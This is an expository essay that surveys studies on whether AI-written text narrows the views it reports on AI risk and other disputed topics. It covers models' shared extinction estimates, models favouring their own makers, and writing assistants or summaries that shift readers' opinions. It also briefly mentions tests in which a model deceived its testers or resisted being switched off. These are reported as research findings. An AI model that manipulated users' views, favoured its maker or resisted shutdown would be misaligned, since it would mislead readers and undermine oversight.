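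Why do the models agree so closely? Kauk thinks they are probably echoing an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. In 18% of the explanations he found words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters". The figure of 10% is also the threshold that Grace and colleagues use when they report how many researchers take extinction seriously, so a model could have absorbed the threshold and repeated it as an estimate. Kauk's data can't show whether this happened. (How repeated survey figures come to look like a consensus is a separate problem.)

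The models may also give too much weight to the views most common in their training text. People who think AI risk is a distraction probably seldom publish estimates of it, which would leave their views underrepresented in that text. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the training data.

Kauk also raises the possibility that more capable models have begun to understand what they can do and base their estimates partly on that. The higher estimates from expensive models would fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if those models had absorbed more of the literature. He suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the models still arrive at 10%, which would be a much better test.

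### How fair is the comparison?

Each researcher answered once, whereas Kauk averaged five answers from each model. Averaging removes some random variation and makes the models look more alike than they would to a person who asks once. His reliability figures allow a rough correction. Reliability here means the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between models or settings, as opposed to chance differences from one run to the next. It was 0.85 for averages of five answers and 0.54 for single answers. This gives:

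- variance from lasting differences: 0.85 × 4.6² ≈ 18.0
- variance of single answers: 18.0 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 33.3
- standard deviation of single answers: √33.3 ≈ 5.8 points

Single answers from models would therefore vary about a quarter as much as the researchers' answers, instead of a fifth. This is approximate, because Kauk calculated reliability across all reasoning settings, while the 4.6 points describes only the default settings. But averaging clearly explains little of the gap.

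Some of the spread in the researchers' answers must also be chance. Someone who had never considered the question might have answered 5% on Monday and 20% on Friday, but they were asked only once. A reference work that left out only such guesses would lose nothing of value. Still, Field's clusters suggest that much of the disagreement has reasons behind it.

The 241 models' answers are also not independent, because many of the models are versions of the same few systems, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Their agreement is therefore not good evidence that the risk really is 10%. The finding about narrowness still matters, because readers consult these same related models. Most people probably use a handful of popular ones, so the range of views they see may be even smaller than the one Kauk measured.

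Researchers' views may also have become more alike between 2023, when they answered, and November 2026, when the models did. A new survey of researchers could check this.

The wording of a prompt can also produce similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a well-known claim that models converge on the same few ideas, and argues that the usual measurements can't distinguish a real loss of ideas from the effects of the prompt and a shared style. Kauk used one English prompt, which described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe before the model gave its number. The researchers may not have seen such a list. A different prompt might well have moved the models' average, but it would need a much larger effect to spread their answers from 0% to 70%.

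The study's most important limit is that Kauk made each model commit to one number, which an encyclopedia article doesn't have to do. A model that answers "10%" might still, if asked for an article on extinction estimates, report that researchers' estimates range from near zero to above 70% and explain why. The study also doesn't show whether models leave out arguments when they write at length. The danger is greatest where a model fills in a figure of its own, as Gooen warned that Claude might have done in the Longterm Wiki. The reader then doesn't see the range of human estimates, and checking the figure against a second model would probably appear to confirm it.

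### Can models describe other people's disagreements?

The closest test of this concerns philosophy, not alignment. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers who had made public their answers to a 100-question philosophy survey. They gave seven language models each philosopher's specialisms, interests and education, and asked each model to answer as that person. One of the seven models was a retrained copy of another.

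The imitation philosophers disagreed less than the real ones. On a typical question, the human answers had between 1.4 and 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same opinion. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work on ordinary opinion polls in which model-generated answers were also consistently narrower than people's, and calls this "variance collapse".

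The models also relied on stereotypes. In the models' versions, specialists in ancient philosophy were about 69 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason, compared with about 2 points in the sample. The 2-point figure is unreliable because the sample contained fewer than five such specialists, but the difference was still only 26 points in a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers.

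Any method that makes a best guess about each person would produce some of this narrowing. Suppose that 60% of a group accept some view, and nothing in their profiles shows which 60%. The best guess for every member is acceptance, so the imitation group is unanimous. Shi and Haupt also switched off the randomness in the models' answers, which would otherwise have restored some variety. Both choices make the result weaker evidence of a defect in the models. Reference works are affected either way, because a writer who gives each group's most likely view will turn a 60–40 split into "ethics researchers believe". On alignment, that would leave out the safety experts who reject the traditional view and everyone who works in both camps.

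The loss of variety was still much smaller than in Kauk's study, where the variance among researchers was about 25 times that among models, or about 16 times after the correction for single answers. The subjects and answer scales differ too much for a strict comparison, but asking a model to imitate a particular person probably restores much of the variety missing when it answers for itself. An AI-written article might gain variety in the same way by setting out the views of named researchers, provided it used what they had actually written.

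Shi and Haupt retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on real philosophers' answers to an earlier survey. The model got better at reproducing which opinions go together, but its answers became less varied. On 15 questions, it now gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. They tried only one training method, with 3,434 examples, so a larger attempt might do better.

### A bias towards AI, and towards the model's own maker

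A narrow set of answers can also favor one side. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' five-item lists, usually ranked first. That alone doesn't prove bias, because recommending AI might have been good advice.

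The salary test by Trabelsi and colleagues is stronger because the models' estimates can be checked against actual salaries. The models overestimated salaries by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. When the researchers then changed only the job title, an AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

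None of these tests covered danger, and it is unclear how the bias would affect models' views on it. A model that overrates AI as a career may also play down the harm AI could do, or it may overrate how powerful AI will become, which could raise its extinction estimates. Kauk's models had a higher median than the researchers but a lower mean, so his results don't clearly show whether models rate the risk higher or lower. Trabelsi and colleagues mention a survey in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, but a writer can be enthusiastic about a technology and still put the chance of disaster at 10%.

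Models can also favour the companies that made them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words to one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini in 98% of its choices. Through the programming interface for developers, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

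The likely reason is that the website includes hidden instructions that tell the model what it is. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o through the programming interface that it was ChatGPT, the preference came back. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Its preferences for companies also followed the assigned identity, as did its preferences for their chief executives, though less strongly. The bias also affected more practical tasks, such as judging job candidates and proposals for security software.

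Kauk used a programming interface too, and gave the models no instructions about who they were, so some may have answered without a clear identity. The same models might estimate the danger from AI differently on their makers' websites, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Self-preference matters more for articles about companies than for extinction estimates. A model that knows its maker, such as Claude writing about Anthropic for the Longterm Wiki, could describe that company's safety record more favorably than a rival's. Lehr and colleagues tested word associations and evaluations, not encyclopedia articles, so the size of any effect on articles is unknown. Comparing models from several companies could reveal this bias, but it would reveal much less about extinction estimates, because models from 33 developers give similar answers.

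## Do AI-written explanations leave out arguments that people make?

Models that agree on an extinction estimate could still give different reasons for it, so their arguments need to be tested separately. On other subjects, models leave out many of the arguments that people make. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five leading language models on the same questions. About two-thirds of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with about one in thirty of the models'. The gap narrows a good deal when a prompt asks for variety. Nobody seems to have run such a test on alignment. The closest subjects tested are artificial intelligence in general, which was one of 155 topics that Wright and colleagues examined, and self-driving cars.

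### Counting arguments instead of words

Opposite claims can use nearly the same words, so similar wording is a poor guide to whether two texts make the same point. Wright and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another denying it, which score 0.94 on a common similarity scale where identical sentences score 1.

They therefore group claims that imply each other instead. A program compares each claim with the six most similar earlier claims and tests for implication in both directions. "Napoleon was born in Corsica" and "Corsica was Napoleon's birthplace" would count as one claim. "Napoleon was born on an island" follows from the other two but doesn't imply them, so it would count separately. In a check, about 14% of the claims that the program had left ungrouped belonged in an existing group, which makes texts look somewhat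 more varied than they are.

Arguments are less sharply defined than single claims, and Kim and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort them. The model extracts each essay's main argument (the overall claim it defends) and its supporting arguments. It then labels pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and either of the first two labels counts as a match. In a debate about overfishing, one argument was for transparency, regulation and a shift to less harmful species. Another was for eating freshwater fish and species lower in the food chain, and against eco-labels. The two counted as a match because both were for eating different fish.

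An essay is more likely to have a match in a large group than in a small one, so Kim and colleagues compare people and models at the same sample size. Their unique rate is the share of arguments that we should expect to have no match within a random sample of m essays from a group of n:

Uₘ = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here dᵢ is the number of other essays that match essay i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction inside the sum is the probability that a sample containing essay i contains none of its matches.

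Suppose five people answer a question, and essays 1, 2 and 3 share an argument. In a sample of three, essay 1 has two companions, and the other four essays can form six different pairs. Only one pair, essays 4 and 5, contains no match for it. This gives:

- essays 1, 2 and 3: 1/6 each
- essays 4 and 5: 6/6 = 1 each
- U₃ = (3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.5

A sample of five contains every essay, so essays 1, 2 and 3 each have a match and U₅ = 2/5 = 0.4. The same essays look more varied in the smaller sample, so comparing groups of different sizes would be misleading.

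A model that judges other models' essays could overlook the same things they do, so two of the researchers checked by hand whether 100 pairs matched. Gemini agreed with each researcher on 93% of the pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 90%. Errors of that size could shift the results by a few points but could hardly produce the gap between people and models.

### Five models, one argument

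The human essays came from two series in which editors invited several writers to answer the same question. The *New York Times* series Room for Debate supplied 1,039 short essays from 195 debates, and *Boston Review* supplied 448 longer ones from 61 forums. Kim and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, without web search. They used three kinds of prompt:

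- the question alone
- a request for a set of essays that differ from one another as widely as possible
- a description of one human writer's main argument, background and tone, with a request for an essay from that person's perspective

With the question alone, the results were as follows.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
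| Unique supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Essays with a strong stance, *New York Times* | 76.1% | 63.4% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Others argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that advertisers had fed the obsession, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred. Across the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human writer's, but the models made only a small selection of the arguments that people made.

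A debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington is closer to AI policy. All five models opened with the word "While" and described the same trade-off, in which technology companies modernize government services but threaten democratic accountability. One human writer argued that Silicon Valley's influence was not fundamentally different from that of other innovative industries. No model made that argument, even when the prompt asked for variety. An AI-written article on AI risk could leave out some sceptics' arguments in the same way, because these sceptics too may think the question treats the technology as more exceptional than it is.

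The 3.4% figure probably understates how much variation a reader would find. Each model wrote several essays per question, but Kim and colleagues reduced them to one representative main argument before comparing models, which removed some of the variation a reader would see by asking repeatedly. The human figure may also be unusually high, because editors probably chose writers who would disagree. A random group of people would repeat one another more often. Still, a panel of contrasting experts is a sensible standard for a reference work on a disputed subject, because the work has to report their disagreements.

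The models may have read some of the older debates during training. In six *Boston Review* forums from 2025 and 2026, most of them too recent for at least some of the models to have seen, 84.0% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The gap was smaller in these forums, but six are too few to explain why. Kim and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers change within about a year. That filter would probably remove much of the debate on alignment, where new experiments keep changing what people argue about.

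Essays that reach the same conclusion can support it in different ways. Kim and colleagues drew their figures for supporting arguments from 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. People tended to name a case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a specific measure, such as cycle lanes separated from traffic. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or recommended something too general to dispute. On alignment, this would be the difference between citing an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, which a reader can look up and judge to be badly designed, and writing that advanced systems may behave unpredictably.

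The percentages depend on how strict the matching is. If only equivalent arguments count as matches, 60.6% of the models' supporting arguments in those debates are unique, compared with 94.9% of the people's. The gap is still about 34 percentage points, but only the looser matching makes it look as if the models have almost nothing different to offer.

The result on strength of stance is less certain because it covers only the yes-or-no questions, and a model's stance labels matched a human check on 14 of 20 essays. A reference article shouldn't take a strong stance of its own, but it could do harm by softening the positions it reports, for example by changing "developers should stop" to "developers should proceed with care". When models argued opposite sides, about 12.7% of their supporting arguments also matched across the two sides, roughly twice the human rate of 6.5%.

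### Asking for more than one argument

A reference article is meant to collect several arguments rather than make one case, as an opinion essay does, so the request for a varied set of essays is a better guide to what a model could put in an encyclopedia. With this prompt, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, compared with about 62% for people by the same measure. Although Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones, they contained only 55% of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. Claude's contained 50%, and the other models fell between the two.

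Half is a better result than it may sound, because each model wrote only as many essays as there were people on the panel and would have had to guess every argument to get a perfect score. The human unique rate offers a rough standard. 65.3% of people's arguments had no match in a sample of up to five, so a writer's fellow panellists repeated a given argument about 35% of the time. A model asked for variety was more likely to produce it than they were. This comparison favours the models, because editors had reason to avoid panellists who would repeat one another. Nobody measured how many of the arguments a second panel would have found.

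Pooling the essays from all five models raised coverage to 73.9% for the *New York Times* debates and 63.1% for *Boston Review*. In the *New York Times* debates, the pooled essays contained 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. These figures imply that about four in five distinct arguments had a single author, and that the models missed almost no others.

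Some arguments have only one supporter because they are weak or eccentric, and others because they are new. An encyclopedia could leave out the argument, made by one writer on cleanliness, that grace comes from accepting life's messiness. But when a researcher first notices a flaw in a safety technique, a reference work that tends to miss arguments with only one supporter will include the criticism only after others have repeated it.

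Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of the main arguments in the varied essays on the *New York Times* debates were ones no panellist had made. Many of these could be good arguments, since a panel of about five people can't represent everyone. But the models also sometimes added the same argument. In the Silicon Valley debate, all five argued that bringing technology workers into government was a necessary corrective for public services, a claim none of the human writers had made.

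Describing a real person's position to the model had limited benefit. When one model wrote on behalf of several people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves.

Automatic grading may favour familiar arguments too. Kim and colleagues tested six systems that score writing, including two reward models, which developers use in post-training to predict what people will prefer. Each system favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in roughly 60% to 75% of debates. Common arguments may be better on average, so this doesn't prove that the graders are biased. But if a model scored the pages of an AI-written wiki, pages with unusual arguments could get lower scores.

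### Factual claims and web search

Reference articles also contain factual claims, and Wright and colleagues measured how varied these are when models write informational text. They inserted 155 topics into 200 prompts based on real users' requests and gave them to 27 models, which produced about 70 million claims. For comparison, they took the top Google results for each topic's name. The table shows their estimates of D, the effective number of different claims, for an average topic.

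| Source | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Models writing from memory | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Top 20 search results | 2,333 |
| Top 40 search results | 3,111 |

The search figures are probably too low, because the web pages contained so many rare claims that the sample captured only a small part of their variety. GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621, 15.7% below the top 40 search results but more than five times as high as GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Claims became more varied over time in three of the four model families. Every model in the study is now more than a year old, so current ones may well have caught up with the search results.

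Within a model family, smaller models tended to make more varied claims. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same likely statements. Smaller models may also score higher on D because they make more mistakes, and D counts false claims along with true ones.

Retrieval raised the estimate by about 70%, but Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that different prompts would draw on different sources. A system that fetched the same few passages every time would probably gain less. Retrieval also helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results.

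Claims differed a good deal from one model to another, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies make similar arguments. This is probably partly because the studies define a match differently. Wright and colleagues require two claims to imply each other, while Kim and colleagues accept a strong overlap. Five articles on AI risk could therefore make many different claims by the stricter standard but only one argument by the looser one.

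### Which answers post-training favours

Editors need to know which arguments are missing, and measures of variety show only how much is missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for the answers that become rarer when developers train a model to be a helpful assistant. They compared base models, which had only been through pretraining, with post-trained models from the same eight open model families. They gave each model 64 versions of a request to describe, in a sentence, the best way to deal with climate change, and collected 50 answers to each version. They then sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

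Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and political change and alternative economic systems less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for smaller base models. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%. Post-training also made mentions of nuclear energy rarer, but a separate group of newer commercial models mentioned it much more often, so not every omission persists from one generation to the next.

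The prompt accounts for some of the narrowness. It asked for the best solution in one sentence, and a climate scientist answering it would also leave out most of what they know. But the base models received the same prompt, so it can't explain why political answers became less common after post-training. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness found a similar loss of variety. Answers proposing worker retraining or a universal basic income became more common, while those proposing landlord or pension reforms became rarer. A universal basic income isn't a technical fix, so post-training doesn't simply favour technology over politics.

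Telling commercial models to brainstorm before answering restored some of the missing topics, but their answers then mentioned clean transport less often. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, covered the widest range of topics.

Proposals for reducing AI risk divide in a similar way. Some people want better training methods, while others want new laws, a halt to development, or different owners for AI companies. If post-training affects articles about AI risk as it affects those about climate change, AI-written articles will give too much space to technical safety research and too little to political proposals. Testing this would require little more than new prompts, but Peter and colleagues did not study AI risk, and nobody else seems to have applied their method to it.

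### Arguments that disappear in editing

A model can also remove arguments from text that a person has already written. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had three models revise the first drafts using experts' feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

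One student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini's revision kept the conclusion but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed careful development and regulation. Another student wrote that the country was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, added that this would be true only until people could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. A reader who saw only the revised versions would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

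Students' own revisions changed their essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a list of numbers. The sentences about Claude Shannon show how poorly embeddings can distinguish a claim from its denial. Some of the shift in a common direction must also come from the models' more formal style. The examples show that models sometimes drop or alter arguments, but not how often.

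In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weak opinions may have been the most likely to rely on it heavily.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a clearer difference in scientific peer review. They examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software had classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability, and their scores were about a point higher. Since both reviews were of the same paper, differences in paper quality can't explain this.

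Editing by a model can make texts more alike in some ways and more varied in others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 1,375 student essays under three different prompts. The variance in scores for how the essays connected their parts fell by 70% to 78%. But the essays differed more than before in their scores for "perspective plurality", and more specific instructions made them differ more in depth of argument. The scores can't show whether the essays discussed different perspectives, since two essays that each discuss three could discuss the same three. The results do suggest that an editor's instructions affect how much variety remains.

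### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can lose an argument by dropping the qualification it depends on. Suppose researchers report that one model resisted being switched off in 12% of trials, in a test designed to provoke resistance. A summary then shortens this to "AI models resist being switched off." A critic might have argued that the test was too artificial to tell us much, but readers who don't know about the test won't understand that objection.

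Models often broaden conclusions when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a result about particular participants becoming a statement about a whole category, a past result becoming a present fact, and a finding becoming a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

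Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. Across all the abstracts tested, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained broad conclusions. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A broader conclusion is not always a mistake, because the evidence sometimes supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text and did not judge whether the conclusions were true.

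They finished testing in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. Later studies of related tasks have had mixed results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) studied the task closest to writing a reference work, and found that AI agents writing reports from sources frequently oversimplified or drew conclusions that the cited evidence didn't support. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini both described modest effects as "practice-changing" when drafting updates to a cancer guideline. GPT-5 also overstated the evidence in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, where it answered that a shoulder operation worked even though it acknowledged that no randomized trials of the operation existed.

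Newer models did better in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, which tested them on summarizing a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. A consensus is probably easy to summarize because specialists have already agreed on what to say and how firmly to say it, but writers on alignment have no such document.

Accurate answers can also be incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without distorting anything, but they still left information out. The models in the study tended to omit the same information, and the larger models omitted more overall than the smaller ones.

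## Does reading or writing with AI move people's opinions closer together?

Text from a language model can change people's opinions on a disputed subject, often by between a tenth and a third of a standard deviation when measured soon afterwards. But opinions can change without moving closer together, and few experiments have measured whether they converge. Nobody seems to have tested AI-written articles about alignment on readers. The evidence comes from studies of other topics, such as social media, raw milk and labour history, and from two small studies of attitudes to AI risk in which the arguments came from people rather than AI.

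### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues reported the early experiment on this question in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They used GPT-3, which is now long out of date. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences. In one group, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and in the other, that it is bad.

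People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey straight after the task, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted writers. The assistants changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed. The effect on the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations, while the effect on survey answers was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

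Laziness explains some of the effect on the posts, which was largest among people who finished quickly. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant argued against a person's view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a flattering analysis later. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. People who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on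 a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Some participants read the assistant's suggestions as ordinary text instead, which influenced them less than seeing the suggestions while writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people putting the biased views into their own essays. That can't explain all of it, because Science News reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their views. If the same holds for alignment, an official who drafts a briefing with an AI assistant may be easier to influence than one who reads an AI-written article and then drafts alone.

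Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Warnings may work better in conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning on people before they talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and found that the warning gave some protection. Perhaps people find it easier to resist a model that argues with them than one that suggests how to finish their sentences.

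### Reading a summary

The experiment closest to reading a reference work is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results on each page, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw the results without a summary.

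The summaries contained only information already in the results, but they still moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations towards the benefits and 0.27 towards the harms, or a little under 0.4 points each way on a six-point scale. The results for the other side were on the same page, and participants spent about as long on that page with a summary as without one. An article on alignment could therefore include every position and still influence readers through a one-sided introduction.

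A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. The difference was clear for summaries of harms (0.17 standard deviations) but could have been due to chance for summaries of benefits. The summary's position had no clear effect on what people planned to eat or drink, or on which policies they supported. Summaries of harms did change both, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

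Xu and colleagues made their summaries one-sided on purpose, but most people who make a reference work with AI presumably want it to be fair. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested text without a deliberate slant. The 1,912 American participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote when told only to act as a historian and teacher.

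All the summaries were factually accurate, but people who read GPT-4o's gave slightly more liberal opinions afterward on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. They averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for people who read Wikipedia's, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries deliberately slanted liberal had twice the effect. The test was narrow, covering two events and one model, but it is the only one of these experiments that compares an AI-written reference text with the human-written text it might replace.

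### When a shift is also a convergence

An article can shift a group's average opinion without moving its members' opinions closer together. Suppose half of a group think developers have a 30% chance of solving alignment in time, and the other half think the chance is 70%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 20 points. If an article lowers everyone's estimate by 5 points, the average falls to 45%, but the two halves are still 40 points apart and the standard deviation is still 20 points.

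The halves do converge if people move further when they start further from the article's position. Suppose that everyone moves a fraction a of the way from their own opinion x to the article's position p:

new opinion = (1 − a)x + ap

The term ap is the same for everyone, so it affects the average but not the spread. The standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − a, and the variance by (1 − a)². If everyone moves a tenth of the way, the standard deviation falls by 10% and the variance by 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The article's position doesn't affect the spread, so even an extreme article brings opinions closer together if everyone reads it and nobody moves away from it in response.

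People who read different articles can end up further apart. In each row of the table, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards what they read.

| What people read | Those who began at 30% | Those who began at 70% | Standard deviation | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same article, at 20% | 29% | 65% | 18.0 | −19% |
| An article at 0% or 100%, at random | 27% or 37% | 63% or 73% | 18.7 | −13% |
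| Whichever of the two is closer to their view | 27% | 73% | 23.0 | +32% |
| Whichever of the two is further from it | 37% | 63% | 13.0 | −58% |

Random reading can also widen the spread when people already nearly agree. If the halves had started at 40% and 60%, the variance in the second row would have risen by 6%.

The first row may be the most realistic for extinction estimates, since Kauk found that most models give answers near 10%. The third row is more likely for questions where users can steer a model towards their own side.

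Most of the experiments report averages rather than spreads, but some results suggest how the spread changed. Readers of Xu and colleagues' two kinds of summary ended up about 0.77 points apart on average. If half of a population read each kind, and the spread within each half stayed the same, the population's variance would be roughly 7% higher than with no summaries. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, which is close to a pure shift. The deliberately conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, so people who read the same conservative summary probably ended up further apart.

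*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that talking with AI could move Democrats and Republicans closer together or further apart, depending on the model's politics. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then revised it. The parties moved closer on education after talking with a model of the opposite leaning: Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans raised it by 5.0. People who talked with a model that matched their own politics generally moved their budgets further in the direction expected of their party.

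Writers who use the same AI assistant can also converge while groups using different assistants move apart. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined 1,290 writing sessions in which people had a positive assistant, a critical one or none. It reports that people with an assistant covered a narrower set of topics than people without one, and that the two assistants drew their users towards different topics.

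The clearest measurement of convergence is of how similar writers seem to readers, not how similar their beliefs are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then edited AI-generated versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-generated. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they used AI, but also more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated.

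AI made the writers who had seemed least confident appear 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who had seemed most confident. Average perceived confidence rose and the scores moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% fall in variance. In the same way, a researcher with a tentative objection to a safety technique might come across as a firm opponent, and readers would then underestimate how many people are unsure.

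Less biased text can also make opinions more alike. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were less partisan than the articles themselves. Each reader gets a fairer account, but people who used to read newspapers with opposite leanings now read more similar text, which moves them from the third row of the table towards the first.

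### Opinions that pass from person to person

A model that edits what people write could also influence readers who never use it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested subjects and told them to keep the original meaning. The models still tended to push the text in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different families had largely similar biases.

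Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how such edits spread. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and other people's AI-edited posts. In the simplest version, an edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the one position the AI leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9, each edit moves a post a tenth of the way to ν, the same rule as in the table.

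The effect can build up because people absorb edited posts and then write new ones, which the AI edits again. Take a group in which everyone pays equal attention to everyone else. The average opinion ends up this fraction of the way from its starting point to ν:

(1 − λ)(1 − m) / (1 − (1 − λ)m)

If people give their original opinions a weight of 0.2, the fraction is 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. If the weight is 0.5, the fraction is 0.09, slightly less than the effect of a single edit. So small biases grow large only among people who are fairly willing to follow others.

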